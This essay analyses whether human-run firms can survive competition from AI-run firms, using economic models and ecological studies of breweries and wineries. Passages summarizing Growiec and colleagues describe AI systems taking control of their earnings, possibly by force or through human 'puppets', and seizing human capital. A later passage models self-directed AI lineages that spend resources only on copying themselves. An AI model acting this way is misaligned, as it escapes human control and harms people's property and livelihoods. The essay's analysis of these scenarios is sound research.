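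The overlap becomes complete if both product markets are so large that extra sales no longer lower prices. Electricity is then the only limiting factor, and the type of firm that can pay the most for it eliminates the other. Potteries can absorb a price increase of $9 per unit of electricity. Software firms can absorb $7.50 if their starting margin is $15, and $15 if it is $30, so potteries would win in the first case and lose in the second. AI-run firms therefore have no automatic advantage in competing for electricity. The outcome depends on how much a firm earns from each unit of the scarce input, so a human-run firm that uses little power may outlast an AI-run firm that uses a lot.

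### Comparative advantage and its limits

Many economists expect people to keep their place beside AI because of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in whatever it can make while giving up the least of something else. Even a producer that is worse at everything has one, as in this example:

| Firm | Designs per hour | Meals per hour | Designs given up per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
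| AI-run | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Human-run | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI-run firm is better at both tasks, but it gives up five designs for each meal it cooks. Both firms gain if the human-run firm trades its meals for anywhere between 0.5 and 5 designs each. At three designs per meal, the human-run firm gets six designs an hour instead of the one it could make itself, and the AI-run firm gives up three designs for each meal instead of five.

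The human-run firm cannot charge more than five designs a meal, because above that price the AI-run firm would do its own cooking, so the human-run firm's income never exceeds 10 designs an hour. If its rent, power and wages cost the equivalent of 12, it closes, even though it has a comparative advantage and trade makes it better off than working alone. If the AI-run firm learns to cook twice as fast, the human-run firm's maximum income drops to five designs an hour. If the AI-run firm instead becomes ten times as fast at both tasks, that maximum stays at 10, but the AI-run firm can now offer a landlord far more for the human-run firm's kitchen.

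*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* similarly argues that comparative advantage implies some human labor will keep some value, but does not determine wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains.

Most of this debate concerns workers rather than organizations. An AI-run restaurant could hire the human cooks, as the agent Luna hired two people for the Andon Labs store in San Francisco. Comparative advantage might then keep people employed while human-run firms disappeared. It would protect those firms only if it also applied to management, so that AI systems were more valuable doing something other than running restaurants.

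### Scarce compute and the horse analogy

The economics writer Noah Smith gives a well-known version of the optimistic case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay that he reposted with clarifications in 2026. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. But he argues that AI needs computing power, or compute, which human brains and muscles do not use. Compute is always finite, so people will have to decide where AI is most valuable.

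In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value in an hour-long medical appointment, and a human doctor produces $200. The same compute would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human doctor keeps the work despite producing a fifth as much value.

Smith denies that cheaper AI would undo this result. He argues that more AI makes society richer and that a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, so the opportunity cost of diverting it to lesser tasks keeps rising. People who earn millions of dollars a year would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

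In ecological terms, the shortage of compute is a stabilizing mechanism. As AI-run firms multiply, they compete with each other for chips that a human-run hair salon hardly needs. But Smith limits his claim to shortages that are specific to AI. If producers could turn energy directly into more compute, AI owners might bid up the price of energy until other people could no longer afford fuel or even food. Smith compares this to agribusinesses that take most of the Colorado River's water while nearby households sometimes run short.

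He doubts that energy is the main constraint. According to a rule of thumb called Rock's Law, the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little over time, so he infers that the obstacles lie in chipmaking. Even so, he advocates in his 2026 introduction some limit on data centers, the buildings that house AI computers, to stop them from taking too much energy and land. An essay on the economics site Econlib lists land and electricity among the things that will keep compute scarce relative to human labor, but human-run firms need both too, so a shortage would also raise their costs.

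Horses are the standard warning because they had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet their numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived. Smith explains that the land for urban stables and the time people spent caring for horses became more valuable in other uses. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) opens by asking when humans become horses.

One reply is that engines outperformed horses by about the same margin at everything horses did, whereas AI's lead over people varies from task to task. If AI is a thousand times as productive as a person in programming but only twice as productive in economics, each human economist frees AI to do more programming. People can also use new technology, whereas horses could not drive tractors. And people own the AI systems, so they can spend the profits on things that other people make.

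AI's uneven advantage over people does not guarantee that people can earn a living, because the price of what they make may fall faster than their output rises. Engines' advantage over horses was also uneven. Horses could feed themselves and reproduce, but factories could build engines for any job that engines did even slightly better. Firms can copy AI systems even more easily. The disagreement is therefore about whether the supply of AI can grow enough to cover even its least profitable tasks, and whether that AI costs less than the food, housing and energy a person needs. Smith's argument requires a lasting scarcity of compute, but that scarcity hurts people if the resources that now support them can be used to make more AI instead.

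### A Malthusian race for land

The economist Anton Korinek models this second possibility in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018). Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that populations grow until scarce resources stop them. Korinek applies this idea to people and intelligent machines, treating both as populations that use up goods to maintain themselves and multiply, and that share something in fixed supply, such as land or energy.

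His simplest version can be worked through with invented numbers. Let total output be the square root of all the work done on a fixed amount of land, and let half of it go to landowners. Each person does one unit of work and needs one unit of output to survive. Each machine also needs one unit of output but does four units of work. The result depends on who owns the land:

| Case | Human population | Wage, as a share of what a person needs |
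|---|---|---|
| No machines | 1.00 | 50% |
| Machines, people own all the land | 1.33 | 25% |
| Machines, people own half the land | 0.93 | 16% |
| Machines, people own no land | 0 | 13% |

Machines reduce human wages in every case. They multiply until they can no longer support themselves, which pushes the pay for a unit of work below what a person can live on. By the R* rule, if both populations live on wages alone, the one that needs less per unit of work eliminates the other. People survive only by collecting rent. If they own all the land, their population grows, because machines make the land more productive. Korinek calls machines that have this effect symbiotic.

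He then considers what happens if machines keep improving. In his general result, human wages and numbers fall toward zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- Machines have no property rights, so that all the rent goes to people.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed inputs that people need for the goods they consume.
- Machines depend on at least one good that only human labor can produce.

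The second condition is a niche difference in inputs, and the third is a dependence that no improvement in machines can remove. The first condition looks stricter than necessary in the simple example. If people permanently kept half the land and the machines became twice as productive again, higher rents would raise the human population from 0.93 to 1.66. The danger is that people would sell their land. Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) notes that machines could accumulate resources because they were more productive or more patient. It suggests a "human reservation", in which people hold property rights they cannot transfer.

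Owning land protects people better than it protects their organizations. A café that owns its building avoids rising rents, but its owner could close the café and rent the building to an AI-run firm. The more AI-run firms offer, the more income the owner gives up by keeping the café open. The owner prospers either way, so Korinek's human population can grow while human-run firms disappear.

### Restrepo's model of work and compute

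*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a milder conclusion about wages by assuming that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. It studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough compute. In this economy, compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

The model divides work into two kinds. Output cannot keep rising unless the amount of bottleneck work rises too or its value grows without limit. Restrepo's possible examples include energy production, logistics, science and decision-making. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. His examples include crafts, hospitality and customer support.

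A person does one unit of a task, and AI can do the same with a fixed amount of compute. Since the number of people does not grow with compute, a bottleneck left to people alone would eventually limit total output. AI therefore works on every bottleneck task, although people may continue to do some of the work too. Similarly, a large enough trading partner produces both goods and sets their relative price, whereas in the simple picture of comparative advantage each side specializes completely.

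People and compute then contribute to output by addition. Before AGI, more compute makes human work more valuable because production needs both. Afterward, in an economy made up entirely of bottleneck work, output is

Y = A(Q + C),

where Q is the amount of compute, C is the compute needed to replace all human work, and A is the output that one more unit of compute would produce. A worker earns the value of the compute she saves. Suppose replacing her would take 5 units of compute, each of which adds $10,000 a year to output. Her wage is then $50,000. If she asked for more, an employer would use compute instead.

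This ceiling also applies to wages for supplementary work. People still do some of this work because so many are available that their wages fall below the cost of automating it. If those wages rose above that cost, AI would take over the work.

The last step is that labor's share of income tends to zero as compute grows. With a million such workers, C is 5 million units. If the economy has another 5 million units of actual compute, workers receive half of all income. If it has 495 million, they receive 1 percent, although their wages are still $50,000. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that the world's computers can already perform 10²¹. In an extension where AI also does research, each unit of compute becomes more productive over time, which would raise wages, but nearly all income still goes to compute in the end.

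Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least that much in total. He acknowledges that this fails if production needs other finite inputs, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. A village that gave up AI would still have to pay AI-era prices for land. Restrepo thinks the harm would probably be limited because AGI could help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, as they do in the example from Korinek's model when people own all the land.

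The outcome resembles coexistence in which one population stays the same size while the other grows without limit. People's share of the economy dwindles toward zero, so by the standard of market share they do not persist. Unlike in ecological coexistence, rarity brings them no advantage, because their work is replaceable in this model and wages don't rise when workers become scarce. People remain because the model fixes their number and does not require their wages to cover the cost of living. An ecological model would make the population shrink whenever its income fell below that cost. That assumption is more realistic for firms, which close when they cannot break even.

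Restrepo also assumes that enough compute can make up for any missing "human touch". He asks whether patients would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI team of the world's best were available. Many might not, but his assumption excludes customers who want a human however good the AI is. Those customers are the surest niche for human-run firms.

### A dual economy of people and AI

Restrepo assumes that humans keep ownership. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) consider what happens if it passes to AI. They define transformative AI (TAI) as AI that can perform every economically valuable task better than people can, without human help. In their "dual human-TAI economy", the AI systems manage their own earnings. Managers might hand over this authority under pressure to increase profits, or the systems might take it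 by force. The systems could act as legal persons, through human "puppets" or illegally.

As long as the TAI respects human property rights, both sides accumulate machinery and other physical capital. People keep running a slow-growing economy with what they own, while the TAI economy grows rapidly and depends on them less and less. The human share of the combined economy gradually shrinks toward zero, although inequality among people may decline because the largest fortunes no longer belong to humans.

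Suppose the human economy begins with 99 percent of output and grows by 2 percent a year, while the TAI economy grows by 20 percent. After about 57 years the human share has fallen to 1 percent, even though the human economy has tripled in size. This is like Hardin's savings bank without the withdrawals, where the slower-growing account loses share but no money. Competitive exclusion in the full sense begins only when a finite resource makes one economy's growth come at the other's expense.

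Growiec and colleagues expect that two economies on a finite planet could come into conflict over energy, land or minerals. The TAI might then ignore human property rights and take all physical capital, an outcome they call the "TAI economy". They note that this conflict might not arise if the AI economy operated entirely in space, as Bardi envisages. The dual economy therefore lasts while inputs are plentiful or property rights hold. The paper's equations do not include land or energy, so they cannot predict when conflict would begin. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) also names energy and raw materials as possible causes of conflict, but its growth model assumes that energy will not hold the economy back.

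### Who owns AI-run firms and who buys from them

If people own AI-run firms, those firms' success can create customers for human-run ones. Suppose AI-run firms make $100 million a year in profit and their owners spend 3 percent of it at human-run firms. That $3 million would support four firms, as in the earlier example. If profits doubled and the owners still spent 3 percent, the resulting $6 million would support eight. This spending offsets some of the harm AI-run firms do to human-run firms by competing with them for customers and inputs.

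If AI-run firms keep their profits and spend them on chips and power, the $3 million disappears. Korinek argues that an economy does not need people to buy its products. Machines can produce entirely for other machines, each buying what it needs to maintain and improve itself. Human-run firms could try to sell to AI-run firms, as in the meals example, but they would need to offer something AI-run firms could not make more cheaply themselves.

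Human legal ownership of AI-run companies may not be enough to bring their money to human-run businesses. Korinek suggests that large technology companies already resemble independent agents in some ways, because they accumulate wealth and spend heavily on improving themselves while shareholders have very little control. If an AI-run company never pays a dividend, a shareholder can still sell shares to someone else, but the company itself sends no money to human-run cafés.

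It also matters how widely capital is owned, because a few billionaires would buy only a limited number of services such as haircuts. Growiec and colleagues cite a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for stock ownership in the United States, on a scale from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (one person owns everything). Universal basic capital, which would give everyone a right to a share of capital income, would spread buying power over many more people. Growiec and colleagues stress that people must not be able to sell these holdings, the same safeguard Korinek proposes for land.

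Spreading income would increase demand for human-run firms, but it would not stop AI-run firms from outbidding them for electricity. A tax on all electricity would raise costs for both types of firm, and which type it favored would depend on how much electricity each used and who received the revenue. A fixed limit on the electricity available to AI would instead restrict AI-run firms more as they became more common. Growiec and colleagues discuss a similar proposal for governments to cap the production of robots and compute and sell permits to the highest bidder. This cap would also raise the price of AI tools for human-run firms.

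### Evidence from electricity

Competition for inputs is easiest to observe in electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data centers will roughly double their electricity use by 2030, mainly because of AI. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) forecasts that their use will quadruple by 2035, reaching 7 percent of the world's electricity.

Under these projections, other users could still have as much electricity as they do now if world supply grew by only about 6 percent while data centers quadrupled their use to 7 percent of the total. Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report* describes a forecast that world electricity use will nearly double by 2050. Supply can therefore expand, unlike the land in Korinek's model, though a factory cannot use spare power from a distant grid.

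Local prices are more worrying. Reuters' *Big Tech data centers are driving up power bills* (2026) reports that electricity costs at the Belden Brick Company in Sugarcreek, Ohio, rose by 90 percent in a year after a long, relatively stable period, largely because of demand from data centers in the region. As in the pottery example, the data centers raise the brickmaker's costs even though they share no customers with it.

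Edgardo Sepulveda's *Deregulation, Not Data Centers, Broke the Grid* (Jacobin, 2026) blames deregulated electricity markets, rather than data centers, for rising prices. It points out that the American grid absorbed loads this large for 50 years while prices fell after inflation. Both explanations can be true, because new demand raises prices more where suppliers are slow to build, and market rules affect how quickly they build. But if Sepulveda is right, electricity is scarce partly because of policy, and changing the rules could relieve the pressure on human-run firms without restricting AI.

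The shortage has also held back the data centers. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026), an advocacy essay, describes a lack of available power as the main constraint on their development in the United States. Some companies are now developing their own power supplies. Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt data center in West Texas that would run on gas without a grid connection, and Microsoft is developing one of about 2 gigawatts nearby with the oil company Chevron. An ecologist might see this as resource partitioning, since these sites leave the grid to other users, but they would still compete for gas, land and generating equipment.

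This evidence does not yet show that AI is displacing other users of electricity. Belden's higher bill suggests pressure on one manufacturer, but it doesn't show that the company closed or cut production. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources receive less than 5 percent of all income, a share that has historically stayed fairly flat. A general contest for land and energy should raise that share. Data center demand also differs from demand by AI-run firms, because human-run firms buy most of the AI services that American businesses use. To show displacement, a researcher would need to find that firms using a lot of electricity cut output or close where data centers expand, while similar firms elsewhere carry on. That would show competition between AI and other uses of electricity, but the researcher would still need to establish whether people or AI systems ran the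 firms on each side.

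## Historical records of competing firms

Since the 1970s, sociologists have collected the opening and closing dates of firms across whole industries, in a few cases over more than a century. Their records include failed firms, which a list of today's companies would leave out. In several industries, small firms multiplied while a few giants took over most of the market. People ran all of these firms, but the records can still show what protected small producers from much more efficient rivals, and whether AI would leave it in place.

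### Selection among firms that rarely change

The American sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman brought ecology into the study of firms with a 1977 article on why there are so many kinds of organizations. They argued that organizations change their core features slowly, if at all, so the mix of organizations changes mainly because some kinds close and others open. Most researchers at the time instead explained an organization's form by its managers' efforts to adapt. AcaWiki's *The population ecology of organizations* points out that the article contained no data, and that Hannan and Freeman acknowledged that organizations can learn and expand in ways that many organisms cannot.

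*Ecologists and Institutionalists* (Haveman and David, 2008) divides the eight obstacles to change that Hannan and Freeman set out in 1984 into those inside the firm and those outside it. The internal obstacles are money already spent on equipment and specialized staff, the limited information that reaches managers, people who benefit from existing arrangements, and a history that seems to justify those arrangements. The external obstacles are barriers to entering and leaving markets, limited information about the environment, the risk of losing legitimacy, and the possibility that a strategy that suits one firm may not suit it once its rivals adopt it.

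Hannan and Freeman also distinguished firms by niche width, the range of customers or other resources a firm draws on. They expected generalists, which have wide niches, to do better in unstable conditions and specialists, which have narrow ones, to do better in stable conditions. For example, a hotel that takes tourists, conferences and business travelers can survive a bad tourist season, while a ski lodge does better as long as it snows.

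### How the number of firms affects openings and closures

The theory of density dependence relates a firm's prospects to the number of firms of its kind, called density. While a kind of firm is new and unfamiliar, each additional one makes the next easier to start. Once the kind is well known, another firm does little to make it more familiar and mainly takes customers from the others. As density grows, the founding rate should therefore rise and then fall, while the failure rate should fall and then rise.

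American wineries followed the first half of this pattern. Swaminathan (2001), in *Resource Partitioning and the Evolution of Specialist Organizations*, studied farm wineries, small firms that typically make premium wine from named grape varieties. His estimates imply that the founding rate in a state rose with the number of farm wineries there up to about 280, then fell. Each additional mass-production winery in the state lowered the rate by about 0.7 percent. This effect is analogous to α₁₂ in the Lotka–Volterra model, but it includes only the harm to new openings.

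Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes (2004), in *Relationship between legitimation, competition and organizational death*, reviewed 71 tests of the theory's prediction about failures and found that only eight significantly contradicted it. This count overstates the support, because about a dozen other tests also went against the theory, though not significantly, and some populations appear in the list repeatedly, including American labor unions, which appear five times. Researchers usually blame contrary results on missing data from an industry's first years, when unfamiliarity matters most. AI-run firms are in those years now, so testing the theory on them later will depend on records kept today.

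In one case that Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes describe, the growth of one population makes a second more acceptable, and the second then takes the first one's resources. If the two cannot reach a balance, competitive exclusion eliminates the first. Human-run firms could be in the first population's position if their use of AI agents gets customers and regulators used to dealing with AI, and AI-run firms then take those customers.

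### Carroll's partitioning theory

In 1985 the sociologist Glenn Carroll argued that small firms can benefit when a few large firms dominate a market, though industrial economists have often regarded such markets as hard for small firms to enter. He tested his argument on newspapers in seven American metropolitan areas from 1800 to 1975. Sociologists call his theory resource partitioning, a term ecologists use more broadly.

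The theory begins with a young market full of generalists, firms that try to reach as many customers as possible. Suppose beer drinkers' tastes run from 0 (the lightest beer) to 100 (the heaviest), and most prefer something near 50. Five breweries make beers at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and each beer satisfies anyone within 20 points. All five would like the center to themselves, but competition makes them spread out. Together they serve everyone from 10 to 90.

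Economies of scale then become decisive, because each unit costs less to make as a firm produces more. Swaminathan cites an estimate that a case of wine costs 100 at a winery making 5,000 cases, 73 at one making 100,000, and 41 at one making 3 million. The largest firms can undercut the others, so most of the generalists close. The survivors move toward the center, where there are the most customers.

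If two breweries remain, at 45 and 55, they serve only people from 25 to 75. People between 10 and 25 or between 75 and 90 no longer have a beer they like. They are too few for a brewery that needs millions of customers, but enough to support a small specialist. In Chesson's terms, the large firms' retreat to the center reduces their niche overlap with small firms, which gives the weaker competitors room.

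This sequence requires economies of scale, a market with one rich center and thinner edges, and some penalty for large firms that serve very different customers at once. Carroll and Kovács find in *Niche width and scale in organizational competition* that when both the scale advantage and this penalty are strong, firms must be either large or focused to survive. With scale advantages and no penalty, one large firm could serve both the center and the edges.

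Carroll's theory uses market concentration, the share of a market that the largest few firms hold, to predict how well specialists will do. Vermeulen and Bruggeman (2000), in *The Logic of Organizational Markets*, reconstructed the argument in formal logic and concluded that specialists benefit from economies of scale, not from concentration itself. AI-run firms could come to dominate a market for reasons other than economies of scale, such as an exclusive license. That market would be concentrated, but nothing would necessarily push the large firms toward the center of the market and away from customers at its edges.

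### Breweries and newspapers

American beer is the best-known case. According to George (2002), the number of brewing firms rose from 43 in 1983 to more than 1,400 by mid-2000, although the business strategist Michael Porter had cited brewing as a typical industry in which economies of scale keep newcomers out. Almost all the new firms were microbreweries or other small producers. The overall beer market stayed fairly flat, so growing demand for beer cannot explain the increase.

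Carroll and Swaminathan (2000), in *Why the microbrewery movement?*, used interviews, other qualitative evidence and statistical analysis to argue that the spread of small brewers and the growing dominance of mass producers were parts of one process. They found strong support for the theory, which predicts that more specialists will open and fewer will close as concentration rises. In their earlier analysis of closures from 1975 to 1990, microbreweries fit the prediction, but brewpubs, which sell their beer where they brew it, did not.

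This increase of more than thirtyfold resembles growth when rare. But the number of firms is a poor measure of how much beer the small brewers sold, and it is hard to tell where a population will settle while it is still spreading.

Customers' tastes also affect how far a market divides between generalists and specialists. Boone, Carroll and van Witteloostuijn (2002), in *Resource distributions and market partitioning*, studied daily newspapers in Dutch provinces from 1968 to 1994. National papers, the generalists, became more dominant in provinces where readers were similar in age, religion, politics and education. Specialist papers also did well in those concentrated markets, provided readers were not completely alike. If all customers want the same thing, a dominant generalist leaves none for specialists to serve. Human-run firms would likewise gain nothing from consolidation among AI-run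 firms unless some customers wanted something different.

### American wineries, 1941 to 1990

The evidence from wine is more detailed. The number of American wineries fell from 989 in 1940 to 330 in 1967, then rose to 1,327 by 1990. Nearly all of the increase came from farm wineries, of which there were 1,140 in 1990. The four largest firms' share of capacity grew from 23 to 52 percent between 1940 and 1990.

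Swaminathan used annual trade directories to date the opening of 1,711 farm wineries and followed 1,389 of them, of which 416 closed or changed owners. He then estimated how conditions in each state and in the industry affected both events, allowing for income, wine consumption, imports and the number of existing wineries. His coefficients imply the following effects:

| Change | Rate at which farm wineries open | Rate at which they close or are sold |
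|---|---|---|
| Concentration rises by one percentage point | Higher | 4% lower |
| Average capacity of mass producers rises by 1 million gallons | 60% higher | 53% higher |
| Mass producers add one brand for every four firms | 31% lower | 23% lower |
| Mass producers spend 10 cents more per gallon on advertising (1987 prices) | 33% lower | 17% higher |
| State passes a law to encourage farm wineries | 36% higher | 43% higher |

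In the first row, concentration means the part of the four largest firms' share that mass producers' size, brands and advertising do not explain. Concentration helped farm wineries in both respects, as Carroll's theory predicts. Adding a time trend barely changed the results, which makes it less likely that concentration and farm wineries merely happened to increase together.

Other results were less favorable. When mass producers grew larger, more farm wineries opened, but existing ones also disappeared faster. Swaminathan suggests that large producers may control distribution channels that small wineries need. He had predicted that additional mass-market brands would discourage new farm wineries and make existing ones close sooner, but only the first prediction was correct. The advertising effect on closures is less certain than the other effects because it was only weakly significant statistically.

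The state laws attracted new wineries, but the failure rate also rose. Swaminathan suggests that the incentives brought in more firms than the niche could support. Governments that use similar incentives to help human-run firms risk the same result.

Between 1941 and 1990, about 3.5 percent of farm wineries closed or changed owners in an average year. That rate is too low for short-lived newcomers alone to have sustained their numbers. But their market share was small. The combined capacity of all farm wineries peaked at 28 million gallons, while the average mass producer's capacity peaked at 6.6 million, so about four such producers could match all the farm wineries combined. Human-run firms could likewise make up most of the firms in a market but produce only a few percent of its output.

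Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes list ten tests, across industries, of whether Carroll's theory predicts closures, and only the one on brewpubs failed to support it. They also report that most studies that included concentration only as a control variable, without separating specialists from generalists, found no significant effect. The effect Carroll predicted therefore seems to depend on which firms count as specialists.

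### Authenticity and imitation

Major American brewers began making their own specialty beers once that market was growing quickly. George reports that some of these beers were as good as microbrews and more consistent, yet they could not stop the small firms from spreading. Many buyers cared about who had brewed the beer, so large firms could not take the specialists' customers just by making the right product. Some large brewers hid their connection to their specialty labels, and microbrewery supporters worked to expose it.

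*Organizational processes of resource partitioning* (Carroll, Dobrev and Swaminathan, 2002) lists hostility to mass production as a separate reason why specialists survive, along with their position at the market's edge, their customized products and the status that buyers gain from unusual goods. Contract brewers, like other microbrewers, are small and sell specialty beer, but they rent other firms' equipment instead of owning a brewery. AcaWiki's *Why the microbrewery movement?* describes them as a less authentic form of microbrewer.

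Small specialists can lose this protection by growing. Swaminathan estimates that farm wineries were safest at a capacity of about 23,000 gallons. At 250,000 gallons, the size of the largest in his data, the rate of closure or sale was about 64 percent higher, although large wineries had lower production costs. Owning 50 more acres of vineyard lowered the rate by about 20 percent. Vineyards gave a winery control over its grapes and let it label its wine as estate-bottled if it met the legal rules. In UC Davis' *Research Offers Caution for Craft Breweries*, Swaminathan calls growth "a self-defeating exercise" for a firm whose success rests on its identity, and advises brewers to start new companies in other regions instead.

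Authenticity protects small firms only where customers value it. George notes that small American airlines advertise their ties to large ones, and people in Hong Kong associate home brewing with uneven quality and poor hygiene. Customers might similarly come to value a human-run restaurant as authentic, or to see a human-run pharmacy as prone to mistakes.

Imitation also succeeded better in wine than in beer. Swaminathan interprets the advertising result as evidence that mass producers could take customers from farm wineries by building an image of quality. Some of these producers sold wine at $7 to $10 a bottle that was as good as wine costing $12 to $16 elsewhere. Buyers who prefer an authentic producer may still accept an imitation if it is cheap enough, and AI-run firms may be able to offer even larger discounts.

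The protection can weaken as a niche becomes popular. In *Bottle Revolution*, Pozner, DeSoucey and Sikavica (2015) describe how the organic farming movement never defined an organic producer sharply enough to keep large companies out. They propose that craft beer is changing in a similar way. Early enthusiasts investigated who owned a brewery and punished impostors, but later customers care more about the choice of beers. They planned to test this hypothesis with online beer reviews. As an illustration, they cite the generally warm welcome Asheville, North Carolina, gave a new plant owned by Sierra Nevada, a large craft brewer from California.

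If they are right, the niche protects specialists best while their customers are few and committed. Human-run firms might then keep a small, watchful clientele but lose the casual customers they would need to become common. Pozner and colleagues identify small scale and independent ownership as the main signs of an authentic producer. Outsiders can check both. For example, a trade association in 2011 defined a microbrewery as a brewery producing no more than 15,000 barrels a year. Human management has no such visible signs, so a niche based on it would be harder to enforce.

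### When small segments become cheap to serve

Carroll's theory assumes that large firms leave small segments alone because serving them is unprofitable. Pozner and colleagues explain that a growing company drops some things its customers value because the market for them is too small to justify the expense. AI could change this by making it cheap to design, price and market a separate product for each group of customers.

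Suppose customers in a small segment spend $600,000 a year, and sellers keep 20 percent of that after variable costs. A human-run specialist with fixed costs of $90,000 earns a profit of $30,000. A large AI-run firm that would have to spend $150,000 a year on a special version of its product stays out, since even the entire segment would leave it only $120,000 after variable costs. If AI cuts the cost of the special version to $15,000, the large firm can take half the sales and make $45,000. The specialist is then left with $60,000, which is less than its fixed costs.

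The specialist can use AI too. If AI tools reduced its fixed costs from $90,000 to $50,000, it would survive on half the segment. The outcome depends on whose costs fall further. The historical records are little help in predicting this, because every large firm in them found it expensive to serve an extra segment. In wine, mass producers did add brands and fewer farm wineries opened, which suggests that fewer specialists might open if adding brands became almost free.

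A competitor that can adapt its products cheaply threatens specialists who depend on location or customization more than those who depend on authenticity. An AI-run brewery could produce a thousand beers, including one for every point from 10 to 90 on a scale of tastes, but it could not truthfully sell any of them as the product of a human-run brewery. In this respect, the microbrewers are a better precedent for human-run firms than Carroll's original argument about the edges of the market.

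AI-run firms would also not necessarily be the generalists. A small AI-run firm could specialize in one town's unusual tastes while a large human-run firm served the center of a national market. If AI made small firms as efficient as large ones, nothing would drive consolidation at the center, and human-run specialists would compete with AI-run specialists in the same niches. The records compare firms by size and product range, so they cannot show whether human-run or AI-run specialists would win.

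### Imitation, mergers and conversion

The main objection to applying ecology to firms is that firms, unlike animals, can copy their rivals, merge with them or become a different kind of firm. A human-run firm could survive competition from AI-run firms by becoming AI-run itself.

Organizational ecologists reply that firms convert less often, and less successfully, than the objection assumes. Haveman and David explain that ecologists separate two effects of change. Process effects come from the disruption of reorganizing and are always harmful. Content effects can be good or bad, depending on whether the new arrangement suits the environment better than the old one. Even a well-chosen change can therefore ruin a firm, and studies generally find that change harms organizations.

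The wine industry offers some support for this reply. In 1950 the sociologist Amos Hawley predicted that firms losing a competition would move into neighboring niches, whereas Carroll expected them to die and new kinds of firms to take their place. Swaminathan found no record of a mass producer becoming a farm winery. Mass producers that left the industry usually failed or sold out to another mass producer. But laws in several states limited the capacity of farm wineries, which kept mass producers from converting, so the industry is not a fair test of Hawley's prediction.

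The ecologists' exceptions also fit the case of AI unusually well. Haveman and David cite evidence that change may help poorly performing firms, although it usually hurts successful ones. Change can also help after a large shift in outside conditions, or when a firm's supporters want it and will pay for it. A human-run firm losing to AI-run rivals would be performing poorly during a large shift, and its investors might well pay to make it AI-run. Organizations that have changed often are also more likely to change again.

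Replacing a firm's chief executive may be less dangerous than changing how the firm works. Among young technology companies in California, changing the basic approach to managing employees slowed growth in market value and raised the failure rate. Appointing a chief executive from outside also slowed growth but did not affect the failure rate. A human successor is an imperfect stand-in for an AI system, but the finding gives little reason to expect that giving an AI system the top job would by itself destroy a company.

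Slow change within firms does not necessarily protect human control. It keeps people in charge of existing firms, but it also prevents those firms from responding to better competitors. If new AI-run firms are more efficient and old human-run firms cannot adapt, the human-run firms still disappear, but by closing instead of converting to AI control.

### Surviving firms and surviving human control

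Organizational ecologists have to decide what counts as a firm's death. Swaminathan counted a winery as dead when it vanished from the directory or appeared under new ownership, even if it kept the same address and license number. He could observe both events, but a transfer of decisions from managers to AI might leave the name, address and owner unchanged. In that case, a directory would show only that the firm had survived another year.

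This omission could hide most of what happens. Suppose a market begins with 100 human-run firms. Each year, 3 percent of all firms close and 10 percent of those still run by people hand their main decisions to AI. After ten years, 74 of the original firms still exist, but people run only 25 of them. A researcher who counted only closures would find a fairly healthy population and miss the 49 firms that AI now runs.

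An owner might also convert an AI-run firm back to human management after the AI system made costly mistakes, or because customers would pay more. Models of how AI use spreads can include conversion in both directions, but a historical record would need to show who set prices, hired staff and approved investments at each firm, and when that changed.

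## Formal models of human and AI populations

AI systems depend on people, at least for now, because people build them, repair them and produce much of the material they learn from. None of the breweries or wineries in the historical records depended on its rivals for its existence. Researchers have used several recent models to explore whether AI's dependence on people could let people coexist with AI without a separate niche. In some models both sides benefit, as in mutualism, while in others only one does.

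### Why an AI population might gain from helping people

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Its players are people and AI instances. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a model. Instances that share inherited behavior, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts about three months to a year. The size of the human population changes in response to AI, whereas Restrepo's model of wages and compute holds it fixed.

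In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI instance earns resources, such as revenue, that pay for more instances in the next cycle. A self-directed instance spends all of them on copies of itself, while an aligned instance gives up a fraction, c, to provide a service to people. Lineages that grow faster become more common, and Lo and Zhao do not assume that AI systems care about people or plan ahead.

Providing the service can help a lineage recover from a shared failure. Instances of one lineage use the same model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so a single fault can disable all of them, and people may then restore mainly the instances that served them. Without such failures, providing the service looks like a losing strategy, because the people who benefit may support every lineage, including those that contributed nothing.

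Suppose a self-directed instance leaves two successors in a normal cycle and an aligned one leaves 1.8, so c is 10 percent. Suppose also that one cycle in 20 brings a failure, after which people restore every aligned instance and no others. After 19 normal cycles and one failure, a purely self-directed lineage is gone. A lineage in which half the instances are aligned is about 40 percent larger than a fully aligned one. It loses half its members in the failure, but growing by a factor of 1.9 instead of 1.8 in each normal cycle more than makes up for that loss.

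If people help only after failures, natural selection favors an aligned share of

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1),

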